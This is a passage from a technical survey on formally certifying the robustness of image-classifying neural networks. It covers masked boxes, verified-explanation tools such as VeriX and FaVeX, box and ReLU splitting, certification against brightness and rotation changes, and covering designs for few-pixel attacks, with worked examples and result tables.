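In another test, Wu treated each frame as a region in which every value had to rise by the same amount. The lower bound for the hammer throw stayed at 387.97 for five iterations and reached 548.68 by the tenth. A frame has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and raising each by 1 gives an L2 distance of √150,528, or about 388. Doing this to two frames gives about 549. If the values run from 0 to 255, the bound of 548.68 corresponds to brightening two frames by one level each. It also applies only to uniform brightening, because the players couldn't change individual pixels.

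### A comparison that would isolate the regions

A clean test would run the same search on the same trained network and images, changing only the partition. It would compare the upper bounds on the whole-image safe radius, because that radius, unlike feature robustness, doesn't depend on the partition.

The test should include these partitions:

- The whole image as one region, to see whether dividing it helps at all.
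- Random regions, with the same number and sizes as the saliency regions.
- A uniform grid.
- Saliency regions.
- SIFT regions.
- Superpixels.

The random regions are the most important control. If saliency regions do no better than random ones, any gain over the undivided image comes from dividing the image, not from which pixels each region contains. SIFT determines its own number of regions, so the other divided versions should match that number as closely as possible for each image.

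The search budget should be the number of images the network classifies, so that it includes those classified in the extra games started for large regions and the thousands classified to rank pixels by saliency. The norm, step size, search distance and permitted moves must stay fixed, including whether a move changes one colour value or a whole pixel.

Because the tree search is random, each combination of image and partition needs several runs. The report should give the ratio between the distances that different partitions produce on the same image, and the number of runs that found no adversarial example. Using several hundred images would make modest differences easier to detect. On a network small enough for exact verification, comparing the distances with the true radius would also show how much each partition's results could improve.

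## Certifying a chosen region with a general-purpose verifier

The grid search in DeepGame can prove little about the images between its grid points. A general-purpose verifier avoids this problem because it works on whole boxes. It can also certify a region without code changes, since the user only has to give it a different box.

### Fixing the pixels outside the region

Each pixel inside the region gets an interval from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Each pixel outside gets an interval containing only its original value. These intervals form a *masked box*. If the region is the top row of the toy image and ε = 0.2, the top-row intervals are 0.7 to 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.9, and the bottom-row pixels stay at 0.2 and 0.4. The top row then sums to at least 1.2 and the bottom row to exactly 0.6, so the label cannot change.

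If the network rescales its inputs, the interval endpoints need the same rescaling. If the intervals are not clipped to the valid pixel range, a proof is still valid, but the verifier may return a counterexample that is not a possible image, such as one with a pixel darker than black.

Masked boxes are easier to verify than full ones. The fixed pixels contribute constants to the first layer, so if only 78 of a digit image's 784 pixels can vary, the network can be reduced to an equivalent one with 78 inputs. The ranges of values inside the network also become narrower, so fewer ReLUs can receive both positive and negative inputs. Linear bounds lose precision at these ReLUs.

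With ε = 1, the box contains every possible value of the region's pixels, so one query determines whether a sticker on that region can change the label.

If a box of half-width ε is safe, the region is also safe within an L2 radius of ε, because the L2 ball fits inside the box. The true safe L2 radius may be much larger, since the corners of a 78-dimensional box are 8.8ε from its centre.

### Finding the radius by bisection

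Each query tests one value of ε. A binary search like the one Carlini and colleagues ran on whole images can estimate the region-restricted L∞ radius. With an exact verifier, nine queries would narrow a gap of 0.4 between the lower and upper bounds on the radius to less than 0.001.

The search gets more complicated when the verifier returns "unknown". In this invented run, that happens at 0.16, so the search tries smaller values to find a proof and larger values to find an adversarial example.

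| ε tested | Answer | Largest ε proved | Closest adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Unsafe, example at 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.16 | Unknown | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.08 | Safe | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.12 | Unknown | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.24 | Unsafe, example at 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.19 | Unknown | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The upper figure is the distance to the example, which can be smaller than the ε tested, so the first query lowers it to 0.32 rather than 0.40.

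This run shows that the region's radius is between 0.10 and 0.22. The three unknown answers don't narrow that range. A program that treats unknown as unsafe would report a radius between 0.10 and 0.12. Its lower bound would be correct, but its upper bound would be unsupported. Treating unknown as safe is worse, because it would produce a false certificate of 0.19. To narrow the range, one can give the verifier more time at 0.12 or 0.19, let it split the box, or run a stronger attack.

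### Letting the verifier find the region

The reverse task is to fix ε and find which pixels can safely change. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) starts with every pixel fixed and considers them one at a time. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the label stays the same when that pixel and all the pixels already freed can change by up to ε together. If the verifier proves this, *VeriX* frees the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays fixed.

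The pixels that stay fixed are called a *verified explanation* because their values guarantee the network's prediction even if the other pixels each change by up to ε. The freed pixels are more relevant to robustness certification, because they form a region whose region-restricted L∞ radius is greater than ε.

On the toy image with ε = 0.3, each freed pixel can lower the margin by 0.3. The program tries the pixels in order from 1 to 4 and frees the first three, which leaves a margin of at least 0.1. It keeps pixel 4 fixed because freeing it as well could lower the margin to −0.2. The region {1, 2, 3} is therefore safe up to 0.3, although the whole image has a radius of only 0.25.

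Each query has to include the pixels already freed, because regional radii do not combine.

When the verifier returns "unknown" for a pixel, that pixel stays fixed, which shrinks the certified region but doesn't make the certificate false. VeriX shows how much the region can shrink. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, a complete verifier, which keeps searching until it has a proof or a counterexample, left an average of 181 of the 784 pixels fixed. A faster verifier that only propagates bounds left 331 fixed.

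The freed set also depends on ε. For one image of a 0, it grew as ε fell from 1 to 0.05, and at 0.01 every pixel was free. The paper colours each pixel by the largest ε at which the program freed it. The colour means that the pixel may change together with the others freed at that ε, though the map is easy to misread as showing each pixel's own radius.

### Invariant, counterfactual and unknown pixels

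In the VeriX procedure, a pixel may stay fixed because the verifier found an adversarial example or because it ran out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, which introduces a program called FaVeX, separates these cases by defining three sets:

- The **invariant set** contains pixels that the verifier proves can all change together without changing the label.
- The **unknown set** contains pixels for which the verifier was inconclusive. When the invariant and unknown pixels all change together, the verifier neither proves safety nor finds an adversarial example.
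- The **counterfactual set** contains pixels that each produce an adversarial example when they can change along with all the invariant and unknown pixels.

Unknown pixels stay free in later queries, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. On a convolutional network with about 24,600 ReLUs, the standard procedure took an average of 45 minutes per MNIST image and left 248 pixels fixed without finding any adversarial examples. With the three sets, FaVeX took about 10 minutes. It left 255 pixels outside the invariant set and found adversarial examples for 160 of them.

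Only the invariant set is a certified region, and it can be smaller than necessary. The paper's definition requires that the verifier be unable to prove the set safe once any other pixel is added. The invariant set in the paper's nine-input example does not meet this definition, because the verifier can prove that inputs 1 to 5 and 8 can safely change together. When FaVeX tests input 8, however, input 7 is already in the unknown set and also free to change, so the verifier finds an adversarial example and FaVeX puts input 8 in the counterfactual set. A user who wants a larger region can retest each remaining pixel with only that pixel and the invariant set free to change.

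A pixel in the counterfactual set isn't necessarily decisive either, because an adversarial example might exist that leaves it unchanged. The verifier never showed that the invariant and unknown pixels were safe to perturb together. Each example found is still adversarial and within ε of the original, so it gives an upper bound on the whole-image radius.

### Making the search faster

Processing a digit image one pixel at a time takes 784 queries. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which tests half of the pixels at once. If the proof succeeds, VeriX+ frees them all. If not, it halves the batch and tries again. FaVeX starts the same way but switches to testing pixels one at a time once a single pixel fails, because large batches rarely succeed after that. It also reuses the branches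 from the previous query's branch-and-bound search. When looking for adversarial examples, it starts from the most promising image found in the previous query and changes only the newly added pixels.

The table gives average times per image in seconds, all measured with the same underlying verifier. The first five rows show times for the standard procedure, and the last four show times using the three sets.

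| ReLUs | Images | ε | Pixels not freed by FaVeX | One by one | Halving | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |
| About 24,600 | MNIST | 0.25 | 255 (94 unknown) | 1,165 | 1,027 | 613 |
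| About 24,600 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 462 (252 unknown) | 1,288 | 1,367 | 1,151 |
| About 230,000 | MNIST | 0.25 | 457 (249 unknown) | 7,980 | 9,165 | 4,447 |
| About 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 733 (266 unknown) | 6,869 | 8,284 | 6,533 |

On the small networks, FaVeX is up to 16 times as fast as halving. On the largest network, it takes more than an hour per image, and its gain on CIFAR-10 over testing pixels one by one is only 5%. The averages for that network cover only three images. Halving is slower than testing pixels one by one in three of the last four rows, because so many pixels stay fixed that most batches fail.

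Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, instead shrink the network by merging neurons that behave similarly over the masked box. The smaller network outputs intervals guaranteed to contain the original network's scores, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program runs a counterexample from the smaller network through the original. If the original network's label changes, the pixel stays fixed. Otherwise the program restores some of the merged neurons and tries again, going from 10% of the neurons to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

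A simplified example in the paper has three inputs, of which only the third is fixed. Merging all three hidden neurons gives a score range of 4 to 28 for the losing class and 17 to 59 for the winning class. These ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive. Merging only two neurons gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that the winning class always scores higher.

| Images and network | ε | Time on the original network | Time with merging | Pixels left fixed at the time limit, original / merging |
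|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s | 409 / 204 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with ReLUs | 0.001 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 / 308 |
| GTSRB, convolutional with sigmoids | 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 / 231 |

The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. Given enough time, both methods reach the same set of pixels, so merging gives a larger certified region only when the search stops early. These sizes aren't comparable with those for FaVeX, which was tested on different networks and mostly at much larger values of ε. On this MNIST network, raising ε from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average number of fixed pixels from 59 to 219.

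### How the order changes the region

Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 1.0, and that at the chosen ε, changes to its four input pixels can lower the margin by 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If the procedure starts with the first pixel, it uses 0.9 of the margin and cannot free any others. If it starts from the last pixel, it frees three pixels, which together also use 0.9. The procedure guarantees only that no fixed pixel can be added to the final region, which is true in both cases. Finding the largest possible region would take far more computation.

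VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that matter least, ranking them by how much the network's confidence changes when it blackens or inverts each one. On MNIST, this left 181 pixels fixed, compared with 294 in random order. But inverting a pixel is a much larger change than ε. VeriX+ instead ranks pixels by letting each one vary by ε and using bound propagation to find the lowest possible score for the predicted class. For a convolutional GTSRB network with ε = 0.01, this reduced the number of fixed pixels from 569 to 356. On MNIST, the reduction was only about 5 to 7 pixels.

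FaVeX ranks pixels by the lowest possible margin, which also takes the competing classes into account. This ranking doesn't always leave fewer pixels fixed than the VeriX+ order. On the 100-ReLU networks, FaVeX with α-CROWN bounds reduced the number from 223 to 204 on CIFAR-10 but increased it from 77 to 102 on MNIST. Looser interval bounds gave 83 on MNIST, so tighter bounds don't necessarily produce a better order.

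*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed pixel order. It uses a linear bound on the margin to calculate the most that each pixel could reduce it, like the 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 above. The program selects pixels with small maximum reductions until their total would use up the margin, frees them all at once, and then recalculates the bounds. For a convolutional GTSRB network with ε = 0.01, this left 322 pixels fixed after 7 seconds, while VeriX+ left 338 after 185 seconds. On the fully connected GTSRB network, FAME's explanations were larger than VeriX+'s, at 333 pixels compared with 313, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

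### Testing superpixels instead of pixels

One can also free whole superpixels. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, group pixels with Quickshift and rank the groups with LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input matters. They found the explanations less complex and easier to understand. Freeing superpixels also takes fewer queries, at most 50 for an image with 50 superpixels if the program tests them one by one.

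The drawback is that one sensitive pixel can keep its whole superpixel fixed. On the toy image with ε = 0.3, testing pixels one at a time frees three. Testing whole rows frees only the top row, because freeing both rows could lower the margin by 1.2. If there is time, a good compromise is to make a second pass over the pixels in the remaining row, which would free one more here.

The segments still need verification. Anchors, a popular explanation method, selects image segments by sampling altered images. When Bassan and colleagues compared it with their verified method, the segments Anchors chose were enough to guarantee the label for only 25% of MNIST images, 17% of GTSRB images and 3% of CIFAR-10 images.

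### Regions that can move

A masked box covers one position, but an object blocking part of the view can be anywhere. *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes the position an input to the verifier. It adds layers in front of the classifier that take the position and size of a rectangle, compute which rows and columns it covers, and produce the altered image for the original network. The verifier can then check a whole range of positions in one query, including positions between pixels.

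The rectangle can have a single colour, or each pixel under it can change independently by up to ε. Independent changes add one input for each covered pixel of a greyscale image, so a 5×5 rectangle adds 25. If robustness is proved for every position of the rectangle, each 5×5 window has a region-restricted L∞ radius greater than ε. Bisection over ε then gives a lower bound on the smallest of these radii.

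On the toy image, a black one-pixel square halfway between pixels 1 and 2 halves both, to 0.45 and 0.35. The top row still has the larger sum, 0.8 to 0.6. But a square centered where all four pixels meet has no effect, because the layers add the fraction of the row covered to the fraction of the column covered and subtract one, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A real square there would cover a quarter of each pixel. The proof is valid for the paper's blending rule, but that rule can underestimate how much a real object covers at its corners.

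Guo and colleagues tested 30 MNIST images on a network with 600 ReLUs. With ε = 0.05, 28 images were robust to 2×2 rectangles and 25 to 5×5 rectangles. With ε = 0.40, the numbers fell to 24 and 8. In the hardest setting, 7% of the queries timed out. An image with an unresolved rectangle position has no certificate unless a later query resolves that position.

To reduce timeouts, OccRob splits the range of positions into smaller intervals and verifies each combination separately. This made verification up to 8 times as fast for robust images and up to 24 times as fast for those that were not robust.

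## Splitting the ranges of pixel values

When a verifier returns "unknown" for a box, it may still be able to prove the box safe piece by piece. Box splitting cuts some of the intervals that define the box and runs the verifier on each smaller box. The whole box is safe if every piece is safe, and it contains an adversarial example if any piece does.

In the bisection run described earlier, the verifier returned "unknown" at ε = 0.12. If it then split that box and proved every piece safe, the lower bound would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. The region's true radius would not change, because the network and the permitted changes stay the same.

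### Why smaller boxes help

Suppose a network's margin is 0.3 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where x is the value of one pixel, between 0 and 1. The two ReLU terms cancel, so the margin is 0.3 everywhere. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, so it combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second. On a box of width w, this gives a lower bound of 0.3 − w.

| Boxes | Width of each | Lower bound on the margin | Answer |
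|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | Unknown |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.2 for both | Unknown |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 for all | Safe |

A verifier that halves every box it can't verify would make seven calls here, and three of them would fail. Linear bounds would need only one call, because ReLU(x) equals x on this range and the terms cancel. Splitting also helps linear bounds on functions where they aren't exact. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that linear functions approximate a network better over a smaller box.

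The number of boxes also depends on the margin. If the constant were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the proof would need 34 boxes. The smallest margin in a box shrinks towards zero as the box grows towards the nearest adversarial example, so the last part of the safe radius takes the most boxes to prove.

### How VERAPAK cuts a box

VERAPAK, the verifier that Davis and colleagues describe, keeps a queue of unresolved boxes. It takes a box from the queue and runs a verifier on it. If the result is "unknown", it cuts the box, runs quick attacks on the pieces and puts them back in the queue. If a box already contains a known adversarial example, VERAPAK cuts the box, sends the piece with the example to the verifier and returns the others to the queue. It can therefore separate the safe parts of a box from the unsafe ones instead of stopping at the first adversarial example.

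The cutting procedure has three settings: a rule for ordering the dimensions, the number M of dimensions to cut, and the number d of parts.

1. Put the dimensions in order, usually with the widest interval first.
2. Cut the first dimension into d equal parts, which makes d boxes.
3. Cut each of those boxes into d parts along the next dimension, and continue until M dimensions have been cut.

This produces dᴹ boxes. The paper's 16-box example, mentioned earlier, has d = 4 and M = 2. The first split makes four strips, and the second divides each strip into four boxes.

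### What the proofs and tests cover

Davis and colleagues modelled this procedure in Dafny, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs about code. They proved three properties:

- **Coverage:** the dᴹ boxes together make up exactly the original box.
- **Disjoint interiors:** two boxes can share a border but no volume.
- **Termination:** if d is at least 2, the program cannot keep cutting forever, because computer numbers have limited precision.

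A certificate proves robustness only if the boxes checked cover the whole input region. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 1 and is split into four equal boxes, and the network changes its label only when x is between 0.6 and 0.7. If a bug dropped the third box, which covers 0.5 to 0.75, the verifier would prove the other three safe, empty its queue, and issue a false certificate.

Overlapping boxes do not invalidate a yes-or-no certificate, contrary to the paper's warning. The verifier wastes time checking some images twice but still reaches the right answer. Overlaps would matter if the program reported what proportion of the box was safe.

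The termination proof gives no useful limit on running time. It assumes no interval is narrower than 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so an interval of width 1 can be halved 149 times. For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, that allows up to 457,728 successive cuts, and the number of boxes can double with each one. A box can also remain unresolved after all its cuts.

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but VERAPAK's Python code rounds its numbers. Davis and colleagues therefore tested each Python function on 100,000 randomly altered boxes and found no violations of the proved properties beyond small rounding tolerances. However, one check, which compares the total volume of the pieces with the volume of the original box, is weak for images. For a digit image with 784 intervals of width 0.1, the original volume is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Standard floating-point arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the volumes would match even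 if a piece were missing. A separate check on the number of pieces would catch that error.

Rounding can also leave tiny gaps between boxes. If the published procedure cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts in double precision, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between them, so this gap excludes no image the program can represent. A proof about all real-valued images would still need to cover the gap. Giving neighbouring boxes the same computed endpoint would easily close it.

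A correct partition cannot compensate for a weak verifier either. VERAPAK finished tenth of eleven tools in the 2022 verification competition. According to the team's description in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), that version tested separate points, spaced 1/256 apart for image classifiers, and was not sound under floating-point rounding. Such a search misses anything between the points, as DeepGame's does.

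### Why images need too many boxes

Halving every interval of a CIFAR-10 image produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. Splitting only a few dimensions produces far fewer boxes but achieves little. For example, halving 10 dimensions (M = 10, d = 2) produces 1,024 boxes, but each still has 3,062 intervals at full width.

Extending the earlier example shows how the number of boxes grows with the number of pixels. Suppose the margin is 0.3 plus a separate ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) term for each of n pixels. The true margin is still 0.3, but the interval bound is 0.3 minus the sum of the n interval widths. If every interval is cut into the same number of parts, a proof takes 4 boxes for one pixel, 49 for two, 1,331 for three and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for ten.

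Cutting the widest interval first doesn't help to choose among pixels, because an L∞ box gives nearly all of them the same width, 2ε. Only pixels close to black or white have narrower intervals, which stop at the end of the valid range. In the toy image with ε = 0.2, pixel 1's interval is 0.3 wide and the others are 0.4 wide. The rule would cut pixel 1 last only because it is bright, even though all four pixels affect the margin equally. The choice among equally wide intervals depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties.

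*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a better rule, BaBSB, which estimates how much each cut would improve the bound, using coefficients that linear bound propagation has already computed. A simple score of this kind multiplies each interval's width by the size of its coefficient. If pixel A has width 0.2 and coefficient 5, and pixel B has width 0.4 and coefficient 0.1, their scores are 1.0 and 0.04. This rule cuts A, whereas the widest-first rule cuts B.

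The score can still be misleading, because a large coefficient doesn't mean that the bound is loose. On a purely linear network, linear bounds are already exact, so splitting the highest-scoring pixel's range gains nothing. The half that contains the worst case has the same minimum margin as the original box.

### Splitting on ReLU states

Most verifiers for image networks split on the state of a ReLU instead. If its input can be either positive or negative, the verifier considers the two cases separately, because the ReLU is linear in each.

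Suppose x in the earlier example ranges from −1 to 1. Both ReLU terms are zero when x is negative, and both equal x and cancel when x is positive, so a verifier that tracks linear expressions needs only these two cases. In an image network, a ReLU in the first layer usually depends on many pixels, so fixing its state constrains those pixels together without splitting any single pixel's interval.

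The first published comparison on Marabou, a verifier that can split either way, shows how much the number of inputs matters. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) limited each query to one hour. The table shows how many properties each version proved.

| Task | Inputs | Queries | Problem not divided in advance | Input intervals split | ReLU states split |
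|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 180 | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| Aircraft position from runway images | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 141 | 110 | 147 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | 300 | 140 | 78 | 181 |

Splitting the input intervals worked best for networks with five inputs. On images of digits, however, it proved little more than half as many properties as solving each problem without splitting, even though it ran on eight processor cores instead of one. Halving one pixel's interval fixes the state of few ReLUs, so the subproblems can be almost as hard as the original, and the time already spent on the original is wasted.

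Splitting on ReLUs can also produce too many cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that N ReLUs can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of states, and even the small digit networks in this comparison had 100 to 400 ReLUs. The method works when fixing a few ReLUs determines many others or completes the proof, so the order in which ReLUs are split matters. A good choice of ReLU also divides the work evenly. If one ReLU creates cases that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another creates cases that take 150 and 160, both take 310 seconds in total, but two processors running in parallel finish in 300 seconds with the first and 160 with the second. Marabou therefore prefers ReLUs whose input range is nearly symmetric around zero.

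*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for high-dimensional tasks such as image classification. This is true when every pixel can vary independently, but many changes to an image depend on only a few numbers.

### Brightness, contrast and colour

Brightening a whole image by an amount b changes every pixel, but b is the only input that varies. A verifier can add a layer before the classifier to compute the brightened image from b, then split the range of b.

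Suppose the toy image may become brighter by any amount b from 0 to 0.6, with pixel values capped at 1. If a verifier converts this range directly into pixel intervals, the top row sums to at least 1.6 and the bottom row to at most 1.8, so the result is inconclusive. Splitting the range at b = 0.3 guarantees that the top row has the larger sum in both halves. The top row sums to at least 1.6 and the bottom row to at most 1.2 in the lower half, and these bounds become 2.0 and 1.8 in the upper half.

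This proves a different property from an L∞ certificate. The toy image stays top-lit when every pixel brightens equally by any amount below 0.8, although its L∞ radius is only 0.25. This difference comes from choosing brightness as the input, since splitting its range only tightens the estimate of the same quantity.

The best size for the pieces is hard to know in advance. If they are too large, the verifier wastes time on proofs that fail, and if they are too small, it has to prove many more pieces than necessary. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) introduces VeeP, which predicts the size of the next piece from the results of earlier ones.

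VeeP fits one curve to predict the lower bound on the margin for a piece of size δ, and another to predict how much of the range the verifier will prove per second. The second curve has the form αδe^(−βδ), which rises because larger pieces cover more, then falls because they take much longer to verify. VeeP picks the δ with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted margin. In one example with a photograph, it started with brightness steps of 0.0001 and 0.001, then predicted 0.0028 for the third step. If a step fails, VeeP tries a smaller one.

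The main experiment covered 14 combinations of network and type of change, with 50 images for each. Most runs had 90 minutes on one graphics processor. On average, VeeP proved 96% of the largest possible range in 29 minutes. Repeated halving proved 74% in 54 minutes, and equal pieces proved 73% in 62 minutes.

| Images | Change | VeeP | Repeated halving | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 100% in 2 min | 100% in 12 min | 100% in 13 min |
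| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 100% in 8 min | 100% in 32 min | 89% in 61 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast | 96% in 73 min | 49% in 145 min | 30% in 164 min |
| CIFAR-10 | Hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| ImageNet | Brightness | 95% in 69 min | 59% in 88 min | 59% in 83 min |
| ImageNet | Hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |

*The MNIST row is for a fully connected network. The row for brightness and contrast had eight graphics processors and a three-hour limit.*

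The percentages compare the proved range with the distance to the nearest adversarial example that a grid search found along the same type of change. That distance is an upper bound on the largest robust range, so the proved share of the true maximum could be slightly higher. The point where VeeP stops is weaker evidence of the maximum. VeeP stops when a step of 0.00001 fails, on the assumption that an adversarial example lies just ahead, but the verifier may have been too imprecise to prove that step.

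Adding a second number makes the task much harder because the pieces must cover an area instead of a line. On CIFAR-10, allowing contrast to vary as well as brightness raised VeeP's average time from 8 minutes to 73, even though it ran on more hardware.

Other changes also need only a few inputs. The 2022 competition included a CIFAR-10 task in which 16 numbers controlled a bias field, a pattern applied across the whole image. Halving all 16 intervals makes 65,536 boxes, a manageable number.

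### Rotations and other geometric changes

Rotation also has one input, the angle, but each pixel's value depends on it in a complicated way because the picture's content moves between pixels. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines over a short range of angles. It fits the lines to a few sampled angles, then moves them apart by a margin based on a Lipschitz constant so that they also enclose the pixel's value at the angles it didn't sample. Shorter ranges let the lines follow the pixel's value more closely.

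The table compares Super-DeepG with PWL, which computes tighter bounds more slowly, and FGV, which computes looser bounds very quickly. The percentages are for 100 test images. An image counts as certified only if it keeps its correct label over the whole range of rotation.

| Images and rotation | Tool | Size of each piece | Pieces | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | PWL | 6° | 10 | 91% | 28.3 |
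| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 6° | 10 | 86% | 0.13 |
| MNIST, ±30° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 60 | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 |

On MNIST, 60 pieces with moderately tight bounds certified more images than 10 pieces with tighter bounds, and took far less time. The 98% result is the most any verifier could achieve, because the network classified only 98% of the unrotated images correctly. But finer splitting didn't make up for very loose bounds. In the last row, FGV used ten times as many pieces as in the row above and certified no more images. It did much better on networks trained specifically for its method.

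The same approach works for scaling, shearing and translation. Translation needs two inputs, one horizontal and one vertical. For shifts of up to one pixel in each direction, Super-DeepG used pieces of 0.2 by 0.2 pixels, which makes 100 pieces per image. It certified 98% of MNIST images in 1.34 seconds each.

Larger images remain difficult to certify for networks without special training. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° either way. It split the range into 500 pieces and took 3.73 seconds per image.

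### Reusing work between boxes

A verifier usually starts again on every piece, even though the network is the same and the pieces come from one box. Two methods published in 2026 avoid some of this repeated work.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves *conflicts*, which are combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has shown cannot produce a counterexample in a given box. A conflict remains valid in any box inside the original, because the inner box contains no new inputs, but it may not be valid in a larger box.

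In 491 queries about a four-dimensional spacecraft-docking system, reusing conflicts with input splitting reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speedup of 1.92 times. For images, the paper tested conflict reuse in a search for the L∞ safe radius of MNIST digits. Each query could reuse conflicts from queries at larger radii because their boxes contained its box. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of digits solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

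The other method speeds up the bound calculations themselves. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scepter, which generates code for one network architecture and reuses it for every box. Scepter determines only once, before processing the boxes, which calculations the architecture requires, while general-purpose programs do this repeatedly.

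In its input-splitting tests, Scepter proved all 80 stability properties of a quadrotor controller within 19 seconds each. The same splitting procedure with auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing bounds, proved 12 within 25 seconds. On 36 safety checks for other control systems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32, and Scepter was 3.37 times as fast on the checks that both solved. Neither set of tests used images.

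Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second on the quadrotor properties. At that rate, it could check about 2³⁹ boxes in a day, which is how many result from halving 39 of the 3,072 intervals of a CIFAR-10 image once each.

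## Certifying changes to a few pixels with overlapping pixel sets

Splitting the ranges of pixel values doesn't help much when the main uncertainty is which pixels an attacker will change. Under L0, a verifier has to prove that the label stays the same under arbitrary changes to any t pixels. Because L0 distances are whole numbers, a proof for t = 3 means the L0 safe radius of the whole image is at least 4.

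A verifier can handle one set of pixels with a masked box, but a 28×28 MNIST image has 80,007,984 sets of three pixels. At a thousand verifier calls per second, checking them all would take 22 hours, and checking every set of five would take about 77 years.

A partition can't replace these checks. Dividing the image into 16 blocks of 49 pixels leaves only 294,784 sets of three pixels (0.37% of the total) within a single block. The other sets span two or three blocks, so no proof about a single block covers them.

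### Covering designs

A *covering design* is a collection of sets of k pixels such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. For an image with seven pixels and t = 2, these seven sets of three are enough:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

Together, the sets contain all 21 pairs of pixels, each exactly once. Mathematicians call this arrangement the Fano plane. As in the earlier four-pixel example, proving that every set is safe rules out all two-pixel attacks.

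For three-pixel attacks on MNIST, suppose each set has 50 pixels. One set contains 19,600 triples, so covering all 80,007,984 takes at least 4,083 sets. A stronger argument, the Schönheim bound, raises this minimum:

1. Pick any two pixels. Each of the other 782 must share a set with both of them, and each such set has room for 48 others, so at least 17 sets contain the pair.
2. Pick one pixel. It must appear at least 17 times with each of 783 partners, and each set holds 49 partners, so at least 272 sets contain it.
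3. All 784 pixels need at least 272 appearances each, and each set provides 50, so the design needs at least 4,265 sets.

The smallest design anyone has found is often larger than this bound.

Larger sets require fewer verifier calls, but each call is more likely to fail because more pixels can change at once. The next table illustrates this trade-off for t = 3 with invented success rates. It uses the Schönheim bound as the number of sets, although designs of that size may not exist. It also assumes that when a set fails, the verifier covers it with sets of 20 pixels, all of which succeed.

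| Pixels per set | Sets | Proved at once | Failed sets | Extra sets of 20 | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71,109 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 71,109 |
| 50 | 4,265 | 90% | 427 | 8,540 | 12,805 |
| 100 | 502 | 5% | 477 | 76,320 | 76,822 |

### Calzone

*Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduced Calzone, the first L0 verifier based on this idea. It works as follows:

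1. Draw random sets of many sizes, run a fast verifier on each, and record how often it succeeds and how long it takes.
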